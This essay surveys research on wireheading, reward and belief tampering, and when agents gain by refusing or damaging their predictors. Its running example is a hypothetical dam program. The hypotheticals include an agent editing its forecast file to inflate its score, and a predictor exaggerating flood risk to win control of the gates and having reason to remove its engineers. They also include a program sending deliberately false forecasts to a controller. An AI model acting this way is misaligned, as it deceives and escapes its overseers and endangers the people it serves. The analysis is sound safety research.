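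*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the inner state of the world from the agent's self-delusion, a function that distorts what the agent perceives. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent has no incentive to delude itself. If utility is the reward the agent receives, any state in which it has fixed its reward at 1 has the highest possible utility. An agent that has to learn its utility function from rewards might also wirehead less directly, by shifting the evidence so that it seems to have a goal that is easy to satisfy.

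Hibbard's remedy is also vulnerable, because the model is part of the agent and the agent may be able to change it. Suppose the dam program values a dry town in its model and again considers changing the 60 to a 1. If it scores tomorrow by the model it will have tomorrow, making the edit and keeping the gates shut is worth 0.99. If it uses the model it has tonight, the same plan is worth only 0.4. Model-based utility therefore prevents self-deception only if the agent judges the future by its present model, just as the realistic agent judges it by its present utility function.

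### Tampering with inputs and with beliefs

Everitt and colleagues work out what follows when an agent judges by its present model. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, which turns information into a score, from tampering with the information that the function receives. In a hypothetical example of the second kind, a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving.

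They also design a small grid world for this purpose. An agent can push rocks and diamonds, sees only four squares at a time, and gets a reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. Stepping on a certain tile puts a fake diamond in one of those four squares, where it stays wherever the agent goes, like a picture taped to a camera lens. Adding a fifth fake removes them all. An agent that maximizes the reward it observes will fill its view with four fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area.

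That last rule affects what the agent's model is likely to contain. Everitt and colleagues consider models trained to predict future observations. Because the agent can clear the lens, the real diamonds may come back into view, so keeping track of them helps such a model predict what the agent will see. If the fakes were permanent, the model could predict every future observation without representing the real diamonds, and a reward function computed from the model would get no information about them. Hibbard's remedy therefore works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

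The reward function must also interpret the model correctly. In a neural network, the model's state may be a long list of numbers with no labels. If the reward function wrongly classifies some of these lists as a dry town, the agent can score well without tampering with anything, by getting its model into one of those states.

Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to find out whether an agent would tamper with the model itself. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it wants to maximize, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward, and even then it may not have one.

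A diagram by Everitt and colleagues shows an agent that takes its rewards from its beliefs and knows that its model may change. Arrows run from the agent's first action to its model at the next step, then to its second action, then to the belief that its original model would produce afterwards, and finally to the reward. No arrow runs directly from the new model to the original model's beliefs, so the agent cannot raise its reward just by adopting a model that makes its situation look better. The new model affects the reward only by guiding the second action. The agent can keep that action in line with its present goal by preserving its model, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that it may have an instrumental goal to do so.

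This is close to the conclusion of the standard argument, but it applies better to protecting the model than to improving it. A more accurate model might represent the water in the reservoir differently, and a reward function written for the old model could score it incorrectly. The agent would then have a reason to refuse the better model, unless it could also rewrite its reward function to match, which Everitt and colleagues mention as a second way to preserve the goal.

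They also consider an agent that plans as if its present model will guide all its later actions. Its diagram has no path through the new model, so it has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Like the ignorant agent described earlier, it will not corrupt its model on purpose, but it will not guard the model from accidents either. Designers might still prefer this agent if they expect to retrain the model, because it has no reason to resist retraining.

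Both results assume that the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can see the model and respond to it, the agent may have further reasons to change what it believes.

### A predictor whose goal is accuracy

Demski and Garrabrant describe a design, which they call unrealistic, in which the epistemic subsystem has accurate beliefs as its only goal and the instrumental subsystem uses those beliefs to measure its own success. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable, it may try to fool the epistemic subsystem. They add in a footnote that an epistemic subsystem that is too strong could also cause harm.

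Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent suggests that a predictor whose goal is accuracy has a reason to make whatever it predicts simpler. If it has no delusion box, a device for altering its own observations, it can try to simplify the world. It does not need to control anything directly to do this, because others act on its forecasts.

Suppose the dam program's predictor issues two forecasts every evening, one for a storm and one for a flood in the town. The predictor's only goal is to minimize the total squared error of the two. In the dry season, the chance of a storm is 10 per cent. If the predictor reports this accurately, the program holds the water, because it releases water only when the storm forecast is above 20 per cent. The chance of a flood is then also 10 per cent. Each forecast has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, so the total is 0.18.

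If the predictor says 21 per cent instead, its storm forecast gets slightly worse, with an expected error of

0.1 × 0.79² + 0.9 × 0.21² ≈ 0.102.

But the program now opens the gates, so the town cannot flood. The predictor can forecast this with certainty, which lowers the total error from 0.18 to about 0.102. The program gets 0.8 that night instead of an expected 0.9, because the predictor forecasts the weather less accurately to make the town easier to predict.

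A predictor that planned further ahead could give up more accuracy now for a larger gain later. It might exaggerate the danger of floods until the engineers let it control the gates, and then keep the gates open permanently. Engineers are also hard to predict, so in the extreme case it would have a reason to remove them.

However, designers don't have to build a predictor that chooses its forecasts for their effects. They normally want forecasts that fit what happened better than other forecasts would have. By this standard, the predictor gains nothing by exaggerating. Storms come on one night in ten whatever it forecasts, so over a season 10 per cent fits the record better than 21 per cent, and training will push the forecast back down. The flood forecast doesn't change this, because the comparison takes the position of the gates as given. If the gates were open, the predictor's forecast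 is compared with other forecasts for a night with open gates, so it gets no credit for getting them opened.

This reply is strong for predictors that people design, but weaker for predictors that they find by searching through a large space of programs. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such a program may pursue a goal of its own, which the search selected only because it produced good scores in the cases tested. If forecasts have almost no effect on events during the tests, the search cannot distinguish a predictor that would do anything to be accurate from one that simply fits the record, because both score the same. But accuracy by any means is only one of many goals that could pass such tests, and there is no obvious reason for a search to favour it.

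## When an agent does better by not knowing

An agent whose goal is purely about the world can still do better by not knowing a fact if one of the conditions of Good's theorem fails. It could refuse to learn the fact, or commit to a course of action before learning it. It could also damage the predictor that supplies such facts, but it would then lose every useful forecast the predictor would have made. Most of the known cases support refusing the fact or committing in advance, and very few support damaging the predictor.

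### When learning uses something up

If learning uses up c units of utility, an agent should learn only if

V_learn − V_now > c.

An agent can do better by acting immediately than by thinking for longer. Neth gives the example of a driver at a red light, who should simply brake.

Delay is one kind of cost. Suppose the chance of a storm is 60 per cent and the dam program can get a perfect forecast, but only at midnight. It has to keep the gates shut until then, because it cannot take back water it has released. If a fraction f of storms arrive before midnight, waiting is worth

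0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (1 − f) × 0.8 = 0.88 − 0.48f.

Releasing water at once is worth 0.8, so the program should not wait if more than one storm in six comes early.

Some experiments do harm. The town might have a floodwall strong enough to keep it dry even if the gates stay shut in a storm, but the program can find out only by shutting them during one. Let h be the chance that the wall holds, and suppose a storm is certain tonight. With γ at 0.99, releasing water every night is worth 80 in total, and safely holding it every night is worth 100. If a flood spoils only one night, the test is worth 100h + 79.2(1 − h), which is more than 80 if h is above about 4 per cent. If a flood destroys the town for good, the program learns the same thing from the test, but the test is worth only 100h, so h must be above 80 per cent.

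A predictor also uses memory and electricity every night. When storms come on 95 per cent of nights, a perfect forecast is worth only 0.01 a night to the dam program, so it should switch the forecast off if running it uses 0.02. This can give even an agent that reasons perfectly and has no enemies a reason to degrade its predictor. But the program could usually do better than deleting the code by running the forecast only in seasons when the result might change its decision, or by moving the code to cheap storage in case the climate changes.

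### Doubt about one's own updating

Good's agent is certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns. Neth shows that if an agent lacks this certainty, maximizing expected utility can require it to refuse information that is free and true.

In his example, Ann knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline to bet. Before choosing, she can find out how the first toss landed. The tosses are independent, so if she conditionalizes, she will decline to bet whatever she learns. But she thinks there is a small probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90 per cent sure that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then bet, and by her present probabilities any bet has an expected value of −$0.50. Learning about the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2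 dollars to her, while not learning is worth 0, so she should choose not to learn.

Ann should refuse even if she would never actually commit the fallacy. Neth gives another reason why she should allow for the possibility of committing it. If she gave that possibility a probability of zero and always conditionalized, no evidence could change her mind, not even learning that she had just taken a drug that makes people commit the fallacy.

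The first toss could not have helped Ann anyway, but an agent can also have to refuse information that would normally help. In the horse race, suppose the agent gives probability ε to updating the wrong way round, so that news of rain would make it confident in horse B. This would affect its bets just as trusting an inverted report would, so listening is worth 1/4 − 1.5ε, as it was for the trusting gambler. The agent should therefore refuse to listen if ε is above 1/6. (This case is an addition to Neth's examples.)

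In this case the report is sound, but the agent updates on it incorrectly. The agent cannot correct for this after hearing the report, because it would interpret the report with the same faulty updating, so it can only act beforehand.

Neth proves that for any agent that is less than certain it will conditionalize, however small the doubt, there is some decision before which it should refuse free information. Suppose that after learning E, the agent should give a claim probability r, but might instead give it a higher probability, q. Consider a bet that wins a if the claim is true, loses b if it is false, and is void if E is false. The agent should take this bet only if its probability for the claim is above b/(a + b). If that number lies between r and q, the agent now thinks the bet is bad but might accept it after learning E, so it should refuse to learn whether E is true before deciding.

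This result assumes that the agent's lapses are unrelated to which action is best. Under this assumption, Neth proves that doubt about one's updating can lower the value of information but never raise it. A lapse that correlated with the truth, such as a clairvoyant hunch about the second toss, could improve the agent's choices.

He repairs Good's theory by changing how it values learning. Good assumes that the agent will choose the best action given what it learns. Neth uses the agent's probability of choosing each action:

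V_learn = Σ_E P(E) · Σ_a P(agent chooses a | E) · EU(a | E),

where EU(a | E) is the expected utility of a by the agent's present probabilities, given E. For an agent certain that it will conditionalize, this equals Good's value. For other agents it may be lower than V_now, but often it is not. With a 1 per cent chance of an inverted update, the weather report is still worth 0.235.

Neth's result therefore supports refusing particular facts. In his everyday examples, teachers grade without seeing students' names because they might give too much weight to earlier work, and investors avoid checking their shares every day because they might overreact to small changes. An agent would have reason to switch off its whole predictor only if it expected harmful lapses in a large share of its decisions. Even then, an agent that can rewrite itself would have a better reason to repair how it updates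 its beliefs.

The agent could also commit in advance. Odysseus's crew blocked their ears with wax against the Sirens' song, which drove sailors to their deaths. Odysseus wanted to hear the song, so he had the crew tie him to the mast. Likewise, before the weather report, the gambler could write a rule that automatically bets on A if the report forecasts rain and on B if it forecasts sun. An inverted update would then do no harm. Ahmed and Salow point out that an agent can even make its action depend on a fact it never learns, by programming a computer to place the bet.

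Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* proves a general version for *resolute* agents, which follow the plan that looked best before they learned anything. Free information never makes a resolute agent worse off by its own earlier standards, even if it has no idea how it will update. As in Blackwell's theorem, an agent with better information can still carry out every plan it could before, so its best available plan cannot be worse.

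However, a plan that covers every possible observation can be very long. An agent with thirty sensors that each report yes or no would need a rule for more than a billion combinations. A plan can replace updating in a small decision like the horse race, but an agent in a complicated world still needs a predictor to work out what its observations mean. The commitment must also survive the lapse, and if the same fault could corrupt the rule, the agent may be safer refusing the report.

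### Evidence that the agent cannot identify

Ahmed and Salow describe an agent that is sure it will conditionalize and should still refuse to look at a clock. The clock, which they adapt from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is unmarked and has a single hand that can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. By looking, the agent can tell the hand's position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

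The agent can bet that the number is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1. Before looking, the agent thinks odd and even are equally likely, so it buys neither bet. If it looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so it bets on even and loses. It would also lose at every other position, so looking guarantees a loss of 60 cents, and the agent knows this in advance.

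The agent cannot work out its mistake because it does not know exactly what evidence it has received. If it knew that its evidence was "52, 53 or 54", it could infer that the hand was at 53, the only position that produces this evidence. Good's theorem does not apply because it requires the possible pieces of evidence to form a partition, and here they overlap. Some philosophers deny that evidence can overlap in this way. Ahmed and Salow reply that the question is at least open, so the advice to look before acting cannot be as obvious as it sounds.

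An agent in this position has a reason to refuse one look at the clock, but not to damage its sensor. If it can rewrite itself, it would do better to record exactly what the sensor reports and read the record before betting, so that it knows the position of the hand. If it can't do that, it could commit to buying neither bet and then look at the clock safely.

### Agents that do not maximize expected utility

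Good's theorem also assumes that the agent has one precise probability for each state. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, study an agent that instead has a set of probability functions, because its evidence does not determine a single one.

In their example, two urns, X and Y, contain ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but the agent does not know how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to choose an urn and then draw a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is 1/2 however the colors are divided, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

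Now suppose the agent can first learn which urn the coin toss selected. If it is X, the chance of black is the share of black marbles in X, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. The same is true if the urn is Y. Either way, the agent's probability of black widens from exactly 1/2 to the full range from 0 to 1, an effect known as *dilation*.

The agent's best choice depends on its decision rule. Under one rule, *gamma-maximin*, it chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Before learning which urn the coin toss selected, it would take the bet, which is worth 1. After learning, it would decline, because declining is worth 0 and the bet's lowest expected utility is then −1. It should therefore pay up to 1 to avoid learning the urn.

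Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better by every probability function in the set. They compare the set to a committee in which each member has one precise probability function. By Good's theorem, each member would want to learn if she alone controlled the later choice, but the whole committee controls it, and its members will disagree. For a member who thinks that all the black marbles are in X, not learning is worth 1 and learning is worth anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, depending on what the committee does next, so neither option is definitely better. Bradley and Steele prove that an agent following their rule is always permitted to accept free evidence, though it is sometimes also permitted to refuse it, or even to pay to refuse it.

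Other theories keep precise probabilities and change how the agent treats risk. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, an agent starts with the worst outcome of an option and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. Expected utility is the case where r(p) = p. With r(p) = p², the agent gives unlikely improvements less weight. Ye shows that such an agent can refuse free information when it has to choose between these two lotteries:

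| | State 1 (chance 1/6) | State 2 (chance 1/3) | State 3 (chance 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious lottery | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bold lottery | −1 | 4 | 0 |

At the start, the agent values the cautious lottery at

0 + (1/2)² × 1 + (1/6)² × 1 ≈ 0.28,

and the bold one at

−1 + (5/6)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 4 ≈ 0.14,

so it prefers the cautious lottery. Suppose it can first learn whether state 3 is true. If it is, both lotteries pay nothing. If it is not, the cautious lottery is worth 1 + (1/3)² × 1 ≈ 1.11, and the bold one −1 + (2/3)² × 5 ≈ 1.22, so the agent will choose the bold one. Asking the question therefore amounts to choosing the bold lottery, which it now considers the worse of the two, and it should decline to ask. An agent that maximized expected utility would prefer the bold lottery both before and after learning, so it would have no such problem.

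### Whether refusal counts against the rule or the theorem

Many decision theorists treat these results as objections to the unusual rules. They think it is common sense that free evidence cannot hurt, and they count it as a point in favour of expected utility theory that it implies this.

Ahmed and Salow think this argument assumes its conclusion. True evidence can move an agent's probabilities further from the truth as well as closer to it, so learning a little carries a risk. Expected utility theory implies that the benefits always outweigh this risk. A theory that gives more weight to risk may imply otherwise, and its supporters will not accept the value of free evidence as a neutral test between the two theories.

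Neth argues that the objection also fails because expected utility theory itself requires some agents to refuse free information. If refusal is acceptable for Ann, it cannot be enough to refute a rival theory. This weakens the objection, but the cases still differ. Ann refuses because she thinks she might make a mistake, whereas the agent with the two lotteries expects to follow its rule perfectly and refuses because the rule will recommend a choice it now rejects.

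Bradley and Steele take a middle position. They think that rational agents can have imprecise probabilities, and that every plausible rule for such agents sometimes permits paying to avoid free evidence. So they replace the principle that doing so is always irrational with a weaker one, that a good rule never requires it. Gamma-maximin sometimes does require it, but their permissive rule never does.

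Ye points out that the arguments for refusal assume a *sophisticated* agent, which predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed. A resolute agent would accept the information and keep to its original plan. Some philosophers reply that it is irrational to follow a plan one no longer prefers. But even a sophisticated agent can bind itself beforehand. If the agent with the two lotteries can rewrite its policy, it can commit to the cautious lottery and then accept any information. The agent with the urns can commit to taking the bet in the same way.

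Under these rules, an agent that can modify itself therefore has little reason to remain ignorant, and even less to damage a predictor. It does have a reason to change its decision procedure before it learns.

### When someone has predicted the agent's choice

Good's theorem assumes that learning does not change which state the world is in. This assumption can fail when other people have predicted what the agent will do, and philosophers disagree about how an agent should reason in such cases. *Causal decision theory* judges an action by what it would cause. *Evidential decision theory* judges it by what the agent should expect, given that it takes the action.

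The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example using causal decision theory in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes, one black and one white, the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either. She has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. Someone else saw what she did and offers the agent a note naming the box with the dollar. The agent is 90 per cent confident that the note is true.

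If the agent does not read the note, it can expect to get the dollar, because the psychologist has put it wherever the agent will look. If it reads the note, it will take the box the note names, which holds the dollar only 90 per cent of the time. The note is therefore worth −10 cents, and the agent should refuse to read it.

Good's proof goes wrong here because it values choosing now by the value of the best single action. If the agent has no idea which box it will take, causal decision theory values each box at 50 cents. But the agent is certain that whichever box it does take will contain the dollar, so choosing now is worth $1. (An evidential agent would refuse the note too, since taking a box unread is evidence that the dollar is inside.)

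The agent could also get the dollar without staying ignorant, by choosing a box, committing to it, and then reading the note out of curiosity. Its choice would still be the one it makes without evidence, which is the choice the psychologist predicted.

Another of Schwarz's examples assumes that the agent follows evidential decision theory. It is based on *Newcomb's problem*, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a clear box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In Schwarz's version, "Newcomb Revelation", the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account.

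Suppose the predictor is never wrong. An evidential agent that looks inside the opaque box will take both boxes, because whatever it sees, taking both gets it $1,000 more. The predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so an agent that looks should expect $1,000. An evidential agent that does not look will take only the opaque box and expect $1 million. An evidential agent should therefore be willing to pay almost $999,000 not to see inside.

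A causal agent would not pay anything. It takes both boxes whether or not it looks and regards their contents as already fixed, so it expects the same payoff either way.

The evidential agent could do equally well by first rewriting its policy so that it will take only the opaque box, whatever it sees. If the predictor is good enough to foresee the rewrite, the agent can look inside and should expect to find the million. The agent only needs to prevent itself from taking both boxes once it knows what the opaque box contains, and its ability to predict doesn't interfere with that.

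Schwarz identifies a more general difficulty with Good's proof. An agent that learns a fact also learns that it now knows it. Someone who learns the ending of a crime novel will enjoy the book less because he knows who the murderer is, no matter who it is. An agent that cares only about the world can face the same difficulty if its knowledge affects what other people do.

### Counterfactual mugging and updateless agents

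Vladimir Nesov published a harder case, *counterfactual mugging*, on LessWrong in 2009. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Omega tells the agent that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100.

By the agent's present probabilities, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

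1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent that conditionalizes on tails and then chooses the best action will refuse, so it will never receive the $10,000 either.

Omega does not have to be very reliable. If it predicts correctly with probability p, an agent that would pay gets the $10,000 after heads with probability p, and an agent that would refuse gets it with probability 1 − p. Paying is the better policy if

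1/2 × $10,000 × (2p − 1) > $50,

which is true for any p above 0.505.

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed the same year, recommends paying. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy π, a rule that gives an action for each thing it might observe, so as to maximize

Σ_s P(s) · u(π, s),

where P is its probability before it observed anything. An ordinary agent chooses an action after each observation, using its updated probabilities. If the utility in each state depends only on what the agent does in that state, both methods lead to equally good choices, as in Good's proof. They come apart in counterfactual mugging because the payment after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

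The updateless agent still knows that the coin landed tails. It needs this knowledge to follow its policy, which requires payment only after tails. It keeps its world model and everything it has learned, but gives the case where the coin landed heads the same weight as it did before learning the result.

Many people find it irrational to hand over $100 for a gain that could only come in a situation the agent knows is not real. An ordinary causal agent can avoid much of this dispute by acting early. Before the coin lands and Omega makes its prediction, it also expects a policy of paying to earn $4,950, so it has a reason to adopt that policy if it can rewrite itself. It has no such reason if it first hears about the offer after the coin has landed tails, but an updateless agent would pay in both situations.

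An agent that commits early has to choose its policy with whatever world model it has at the time. If that model is wrong about how Omega works, the agent may commit to paying for nothing. A policy that allows for later discoveries about Omega is therefore better than a bare promise to pay, and the agent must predict well to write such a policy.

Updatelessness also restores much of the guarantee in Good's theorem. An updateless agent's policy can include a rule to ignore an observation, so receiving that observation leaves all its policies available. If other people respond only to its policy, free information cannot make it worse off in expectation, judged by its original probabilities. But if they respond to its having the information or to its ability to reason well, it may still do better without that information or ability.

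### Parfit's armed robbery

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes a man who makes himself irrational on purpose, an idea Parfit took from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A robber breaks into the man's house, orders him to open his safe, and threatens to start shooting the man's children unless he hands over his gold within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away.

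If the man gives the robber the gold, the robber may kill the whole family, since they could describe his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. But the man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time. He drinks it, and soon he is staggering about, saying that he loves his children and asking the robber to kill them. Threats no longer affect him. The robber cannot make him open the safe, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive. The robber also has less reason to kill the man, who is now unlikely to remember the car's license plate number.

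The man wanted to protect his family throughout, and he judged the drug by that goal and foresaw its effects. The standard argument assumes that better reasoning leads to better results. That assumption fails here because the robber could see how well the man was reasoning and was using it against him. Unlike the note or the opaque box, this case supports sabotaging one's own mind. The drug damages more than the man's world model. He may still know that the gun is loaded, but the drug breaks the connection between what he expects and what he does.

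If the man could have made himself unable to respond to threats, and proved it, he could have kept the rest of his mind intact. A safe that nobody could open for an hour would also have worked, if the robber believed it was locked. If the man had never heard the threat, and the robber had known this, the robber would have had little reason to carry it out. The man needs the drug because he has none of these options and the robber can see that it works.

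Suppose the dam program faces a similar threat. An extortionist says he will blow up the gates and flood the town tonight unless the program sends him the water. The program refuses, and estimates a 30 per cent chance that he will do it. With a perfect forecast, an ordinary night is worth 0.88, so this one is worth 0.7 × 0.88, or about 0.62. If the program visibly destroys its predictor, it will have to release water without a forecast, and an ordinary night will be worth only 0.8. Destroying the predictor is worthwhile tonight only if it reduces the chance of an attack below 23 per cent. The chance would have to fall further if the program could not restore the predictor tomorrow.

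The program would do better to remove only the part of its predictor that predicts what extortionists will do, and keep the rain forecast. It would do better still to adopt a rule of never giving in to threats and let the extortionist inspect it. Anyone who can examine the program well enough to see that its predictor is broken may also be able to read such a rule. But the extortionist might suspect that the program will change the rule back once he acts on his threat, whereas a predictor with no backup is hard to rebuild in a few minutes. An agent under threat therefore has a reason to destroy its predictor only if others can see the damage and would not believe a commitment.

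## Whether the predictor must be walled off from the goal-seeking part

An agent that meets every premise of the standard argument could have full access to its predictor and still leave it intact. But most agents first have to learn to choose well, and Demski's 2019 essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* argues that they may be able to learn this only with a predictor that their goals cannot corrupt.

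### Why learning to act depends on prediction

*Credit assignment* is the problem of turning feedback into improvements. It is harder for an agent that is learning to act than for a predictor, partly because the agent never sees what its other options would have led to. It may also be unclear which action caused an outcome. If the town floods on Friday, the dam program may have caused it by holding the water on Thursday, or by straining a gate motor in March.

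One common solution is *actor-critic learning*, which splits the work in two. A *critic* learns to forecast how much utility the agent will get from now on, and an *actor* learns which actions to take. If V is the critic's forecast and u is the utility the agent gets at this step, the action earns credit equal to

u + γ · V(after the action) − V(before it).

An action with positive credit becomes more likely. The critic only has to forecast the agent's success, not events in the wider world, but it is still a predictor and can learn from its own errors.

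The method fails if the actor can tamper with the critic's input. Suppose the dam program's actor can write to the forecast file, on a single night with no discounting. With the chance of a storm at 60 per cent, the critic's estimate is 0.8. If the actor happens to change the 60 to a 1, the estimate rises to 0.99, so the edit earns a credit of 0.19. The program then holds the water and gets 0.4 on average, which is 0.59 below the estimate. That shortfall counts against the later decision to hold the water, so the edit keeps its credit. The critic might eventually learn that edited forecasts tend to precede floods, but only after several floods.

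Demski concludes that learning agents seem to need two levels, an "incorruptible" epistemic system that learns from its errors and an instrumental part that learns from the epistemic system. He cites a precedent for the danger in work that the computer scientist John Holland began in the 1970s on learning systems made of many small rules. The rules gave each other credit for useful work. Some accumulated credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves, and researchers found this hard to prevent.

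In an essay he calls "slightly crazy", Demski discusses several ways to learn without a separate predictor. Evolution is one, because reproductive success directly favours some genomes over others, but an animal can't use that signal to learn during its own life. Schmidhuber designed a learner that undoes its latest changes whenever its recent average reward falls below its lifetime average. Demski compares it to a person who gets amnesia after every rough period. The learner learns nothing if rewards keep falling for reasons it can't control.

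*Policy-gradient* methods are a more serious exception. They give every earlier action some credit for each reward, so useless actions often get credit too, but over many trials these errors cancel out and good actions get more credit. Demski objects that the agent would have to return to the same situations repeatedly. In the discussion that followed, a reader suggested giving less credit to actions further in the past, and Demski accepted this as a plausible counterexample. The main argument for a separate predictor is therefore that it speeds up learning, which matters a great deal if the agent can't survive many floods.

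### Two complaints about the two-level design

Demski finds this design unsatisfying, first because goals ought to influence what an agent predicts. A predictor that aims only at accuracy has no reason to devote more memory to rain than to the movements of birds, even though the dam program needs forecasts of rain and not of birds. But any channel that lets goals direct the predictor might also let them corrupt it.

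His other complaint is that the design looks like two agents, one maximizing utility and the other maximizing accuracy. He doubts that such an agent would tile, meaning that it would keep this structure in its successors. If the agent needed the structure to learn, freeing itself from its protected predictor would remove part of what made it an agent.

A reader replied that an ordinary predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to make it more accurate, rather than searching for ways to maximize its accuracy. Demski agreed that he had overdramatized. In his revised account, the predictor corrects each error as it comes and never plans ahead, and the agent is built on top of it. The agent still seems to need protection from itself, because if it could freely manipulate the predictor, it could spoil its own learning by wireheading.

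This weakens the second complaint but not the first. People solving a difficult integral choose which manipulation to try next, much as they choose any other action. A highly capable agent presumably needs to direct its own reasoning in this way, and a fixed procedure would not let it. Demski wants a framework that allows such choices without letting the goal-seeking part bias the predictor to make itself look good.

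### The calculator and the four stages

In a 2021 comment on the essay, Byrnes offered himself as a counterexample to the second complaint. He wants his epistemic system to have accurate beliefs, and he thinks of it as a tool, like a pocket calculator. A calculator can be useful without sharing its user's goals. An agent that sees its predictor this way has a reason to give its successors one too, even though the predictor's objective is accuracy and the agent's is something else.

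In his reply, Byrnes assumes that the agent cares about a world that exists independently of its beliefs. He does not expect an artificial agent to start out that way, and he divides its development into three stages. Demski broadly agrees and adds a fourth stage.

| Stage | Can the agent corrupt its predictor? | Does it see why it should not? | What can protect the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | The agent's lack of ability |
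| 2 | Yes | No | Design and training |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Incentive |
| 4 | Yes, and it can find false beliefs that help | Yes | Incentive, with exceptions |

Protection by design matters most in the second stage, when an agent can edit its predictor but doesn't understand what the edit will lead to. An actor that earns credit for changing the 60 to a 1 is in this stage. Training may correct it too late, or not at all if the agent has set a probability to zero. Byrnes concedes that an intelligent agent determined to plant false beliefs will succeed if its goal-seeking part has any influence over its predictor. But he points out that designers at this stage are dealing with a clumsy agent, not a superintelligent adversary. They need a barrier that will stop the agent until it has its own reasons to leave its predictor alone.

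Byrnes and Demski describe the move to the third stage differently. Byrnes hopes that the agent will develop goals about the real world, and infers that it will then want accurate beliefs. Demski writes that the agent will see why caution is wise once it is "pretty smart". Byrnes's version is safer because intelligence alone is not enough. The reward-seeking agent with a delusion box understood what the box did and used it anyway. If an agent's goal is a high reading, it never enters the third stage, and the barrier that restrained it in the second stage has to keep working against an increasingly capable agent.

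In the fourth stage, the agent may find ways of organizing itself that include false beliefs and actually serve its goals. Suppose the town has grown, and a flood now scores −1 instead of 0. Holding the water is now worth 1 − 2p, where p is the chance of a storm, so the dam program should release water whenever p is above 10 per cent. If the gate controller is a sealed unit that releases water only above 20 per cent, the program can get the right decisions by doubling every forecast it sends to the controller. Replacing the controller would be better than sending it false forecasts, and the program should keep the true forecasts for other uses.

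Demski is not worried about such cases, because an agent this capable would know the dangers and still judge the change worthwhile. That is a reason to trust the agent's competence, but whether people should welcome the change also depends on what the agent wants.

### Limited influence in the brain

Byrnes would address the first complaint by letting goals influence the predictor in ways that make corruption difficult. He thinks the human brain does this in three ways. The goal-seeking part influences what a person looks at, reads and talks about. It partly controls the *learning rate*, which sets how strongly each experience changes the brain's model. It also affects which memories the brain replays, and replaying a memory more often has much the same effect as learning from it at a higher rate.

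In all three cases, the predictor still updates towards whatever the person observed. Byrnes adds that other built-in brain processes also mark some experiences as important, and that the goal-seeking part has no straightforward way to stop them.

These limits matter because an agent can acquire a false belief even if every update moves towards the truth. Suppose storms come on a share q of nights, and the dam program keeps a single number p as its forecast. After each storm it moves p towards 1 at a learning rate m, and after each dry night it moves p towards 0 at a rate n. On average, p settles where the two pulls balance:

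q · m · (1 − p) = (1 − q) · n · p.

If the rates are equal, p settles at q, the true frequency. But suppose q is 0.6 and the goal-seeking part, which prefers a full reservoir, cuts the rate after storms to a tenth of the rate after dry nights. Then p settles at about 0.13, and the program holds the water every night. If built-in processes keep the rate after storms at no less than half the rate after dry nights, p can't settle below about 0.43, so the program still releases water. In this example, any floor above one sixth of the rate after dry nights is high enough. (This example is not from Byrnes's account.) Designers could also make the goal-seeking part set the rate before it knows whether a storm has come, so that it can't lower the rate because a storm is unwelcome.

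The neuroscience supports some parts of this picture better than others. In *Acetylcholine = Learning rate (aka plasticity)*, Byrnes collects evidence that the chemical messenger acetylcholine sets the brain's learning rate. Drugs that block one type of acetylcholine receptor can cause severe amnesia for new events. In one experiment, people who took such a drug did worse on tasks that involved storing new information, but not on tasks that used working memory or existing memories. Stimulating acetylcholine-releasing fibres that run to the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, sped up learning.

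Byrnes warns that he is not an expert on acetylcholine and that his case rests on a quick skim of the literature. He also expects acetylcholine to do other things, such as preparing the brain to react faster. The people who took the blocking drug also reacted more slowly, which fits a general role in alertness as well as one in learning.

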